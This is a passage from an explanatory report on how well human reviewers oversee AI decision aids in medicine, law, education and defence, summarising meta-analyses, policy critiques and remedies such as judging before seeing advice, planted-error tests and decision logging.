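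Compensation gives lawyers a reason to investigate and hospitals a reason to keep records. Medicine has an established compensation system, though that system may also push doctors to follow advice they doubt, because disagreeing with a correct AI looks bad in court. Education has little comparable. The remedies there were a clean record for Newby and better grades for the A-level pupils. In war, a compensation claim can fail without any public explanation, as one did after the raid on al-Baghdadi.

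Secrecy makes accountability harder in defence. People who know a building cannot see the target list before a strike, so they could not use the school's own website to show that the American database was wrong. Secrecy also limits what people inside the military know, and commanders in Gaza did not always learn that a finding came from an algorithm. Companies keep secrets too, but a European court can order a credit agency to hand over its method, whereas the UN mission could not make the US government answer its letters.

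### Humans and AI together

Experiments can show how often review works, because the researchers know the right answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as with a background decision aid.

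They compared each human-AI pair with the human alone, and then with whichever of the two did better alone. They used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the pair scored 2.3 points lower.

| Human with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis, mostly older AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
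|---|---|---|
| Human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people, but on average the stronger partner alone would have done better than the pair. For decisions between fixed options, the loss in the 2024 analysis was 0.27. When the human was better alone, the pair beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54.

One experiment in the analysis shows both patterns. People working alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 73% for the AI and 69% for the two together. People were 81% accurate at identifying birds, compared with 73% for the AI and 90% for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. That would explain why review by very experienced radiologists did less harm than review by beginners.

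The 2026 figures come from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a version of the earlier analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear. By October it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Only 171 of the results allowed a comparison with the better partner. The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap (−0.39 to −0.07 in 2024 and −0.52 to −0.18 in 2026), so this is not good evidence that pairs have got worse. The agents also extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

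The two analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its advice. That result does not mean that explanations help people catch the AI's errors. If the AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept its advice more often will raise their average score, even if they also accept more of its mistakes.

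The averages undermine the assumption that adding a person to a good system makes it safer, but they don't show that institutions should remove the reviewer. They measure performance on tasks that researchers chose, and they give a harmless mistake the same weight as a fatal one. Better design can also reduce the loss from adding a person. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which the AI compared its analysis with the doctor's, the AI alone scored slightly higher than the doctors who used it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

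### Whether oversight rules protect flawed tools

Ben Green makes a stronger objection to that assumption in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found that they relied on people to oversee algorithms in ways that most research suggests people cannot. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Green argues that oversight rules do harm by reassuring the public that a flawed tool is safe to use and by shifting blame from those who chose it to those who operate it.

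In his clearest example, Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said the technology had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it.

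Green also finds a contradiction in *Loomis*. The court said a score must not determine the sentence, but a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them. If it may only support a sentence the judge would have given anyway, there is no reason to buy it.

Green would require an agency to justify a tool in writing before using it and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval.

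The evidence that people are poor overseers is strong, although the bird experiment shows that a person can add a great deal when they are better at the subject than the machine. The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad tools rests on examples, and nobody has compared places with and without such rules to see which adopted worse software.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts that overseers are unreliable but argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that democracies already make use of fallible people by designing institutions that do not depend on trusting them. His principles include limited terms, collective decisions, published reasons and the right to go to court. He also distinguishes people who take part in a decision from those who audit it afterwards, for example by checking the system's logs. An auditor has no deadline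 to meet and has not already agreed with the advice.

The two proposals work better together. Green's test could stop a weak tool before anyone uses it, but approval offers little protection if a record later goes out of date or officers lower a threshold. Laux's safeguards would continue after adoption, though overseers who all read the same database would still make the same mistake.

Both proposals need openness, so they are weakest in defence. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes human oversight as the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI in intelligence work that uses public sources. The only directly relevant evidence it cites is a small test in which experts judged fabricated cyber threat reports genuine as often as real ones. An army could at least run such tests in secret and show the results to a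 legislative committee.

### Why professionals use AI or avoid it

Professionals can also protect themselves from a poor tool by not using it. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed 16 people in the United States who worked in medicine, law, journalism, and public health and welfare, or did research with people in those fields. Their choices about using AI depended on their professional background, their opinion of the model, and the consequences for themselves and for others.

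Lawyers, journalists and public-sector staff used AI to search large sets of documents. Doctors seldom did, although they spend much of their time reading patients' histories. Part of the difference is how easily a user can spot a mistake. A wrong summary of a patient's history looks much like a right one, whereas a public health worker was happy to ask AI for spreadsheet formulas because a wrong formula does not work.

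Liability was another reason. One interviewee in medicine, speaking from a doctor's point of view, did not want to take instructions from an algorithm "unless they're going to take the liability away". Some companies promise to compensate law firms for a chatbot's errors, but the lawyer is still accountable to the client. An interviewee in law objected that defence lawyers could once cross-examine the probation officer who judged a defendant's risk, but now cannot question the score they face.

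Some evidence supports the fear of blame. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine being patients and watch a technician perform an ultrasound scan, and combined the results with those of 157 people in a similar study of academic advice. When the expert made a mistake, people trusted the expert less, even if an AI caught it and the outcome was good. Their trust in the AI hardly changed, which is partly reasonable because the AI in these studies was always right. Still, professionals who let AI check their work may lose people's trust over errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

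Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these views are, and none came from education or defence. The study also covered only people who could choose whether to use a tool, unlike the nurses in Henderson, who had a protocol, and the planners at Centcom, who had Maven. When an institution makes a tool compulsory, it loses the warning it would get if staff quietly stopped using it.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

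Asking reviewers for their own judgment before they see the advice is supported by the most experiments. Agudo and colleagues had laypeople in Spain judge defendants from witness statements with the help of an AI. When the AI was wrong, people were less accurate if they saw its verdict before giving their own. Earlier experiments on predictions for bail decisions and on estimating the carbohydrates in meals gave similar results.

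But the remedy has failed elsewhere. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which none of three methods for making them think harder reduced bias from AI recommendations. When the advice was mostly good, doctors in the Everett trial did no better by answering first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that the methods that reduce over-reliance most also tend to frustrate users, who may then look for ways around them.

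The value of having reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's advice depends on how often that advice is wrong. Suppose judging first gives a reviewer 20 more right answers in every 100 cases where the advice is wrong, and three fewer in every 100 where it is right. If all errors count equally, judging first helps only when more than about 13% of the advice is wrong. If the AI is very accurate, it would make sense to require this step only where a missed error could be disastrous.

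Cues that show the reviewer how reliable the advice is in a particular case come next. The evidence for them is one randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which a traffic-light signal and a reminder of the chatbot's general accuracy raised doctors' scores. But in the 2024 meta-analysis, displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Cues from other models may work better than a system's rating of itself.

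Airports have long tested reviewers with planted errors. Software adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and immediately shows the screener whether they caught it. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. The feedback matters because real threats are rare, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. Planting errors is a proven way to measure reviewers, but there is less evidence that it makes them better at finding real errors.

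Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, explain how to score such a test. Counting only the errors caught would reward a reviewer who rejects everything, so they use a measure from signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of good advice rejected)

Here *z* converts a percentage into its position on a normal curve, with 50% at zero. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and rejects 5% of good advice has a *d′* of 1.64. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors but rejects 30% of good advice is worse at telling errors from good advice, with a *d′* of 1.37. A small test will not distinguish these two reviewers, because even 100 cases of wrong advice and 100 of right advice leave a standard error of about 0.25 in each score. Tests that use planted errors also measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that someone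 thought to plant.

Some of these tests should take place with the aid switched off. In a numerical example by Gan and Gan, people with the best automated checker catch 99.3% of errors while it works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped paying for practice. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75%. These figures come from a model, not a workplace, but regulators in other fields already guard against this danger. US reactor operators, for example, must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter and pass an annual test. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to be competent but does not specify how they should maintain their skills.

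No trial has tested whether it helps to log the advice and what people did with it. The argument for logging is that investigators have so often lacked these records. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) compare data loggers with aircraft flight recorders in their *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*. If a hospital also recorded the eventual diagnosis, it could calculate how often its doctors reject good and bad advice, and so whether their review helps. Doctors already worry about such records, so the hospital would have to decide in advance who may read them.

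The case for making a named person responsible for data quality rests mainly on Minab, where that person would have had a strong reason to connect the analyst's note to the target list. The measure takes few resources and is probably a good one, but nobody can show that it would have saved the school.

Affordable appeals come last only because there is no evidence that they improve the original decision. They do correct some mistakes afterwards, as thousands of rescored essays in Texas show, but a fee can discourage families from appealing. Automatically rereading essays that score near a pass mark avoids that problem.
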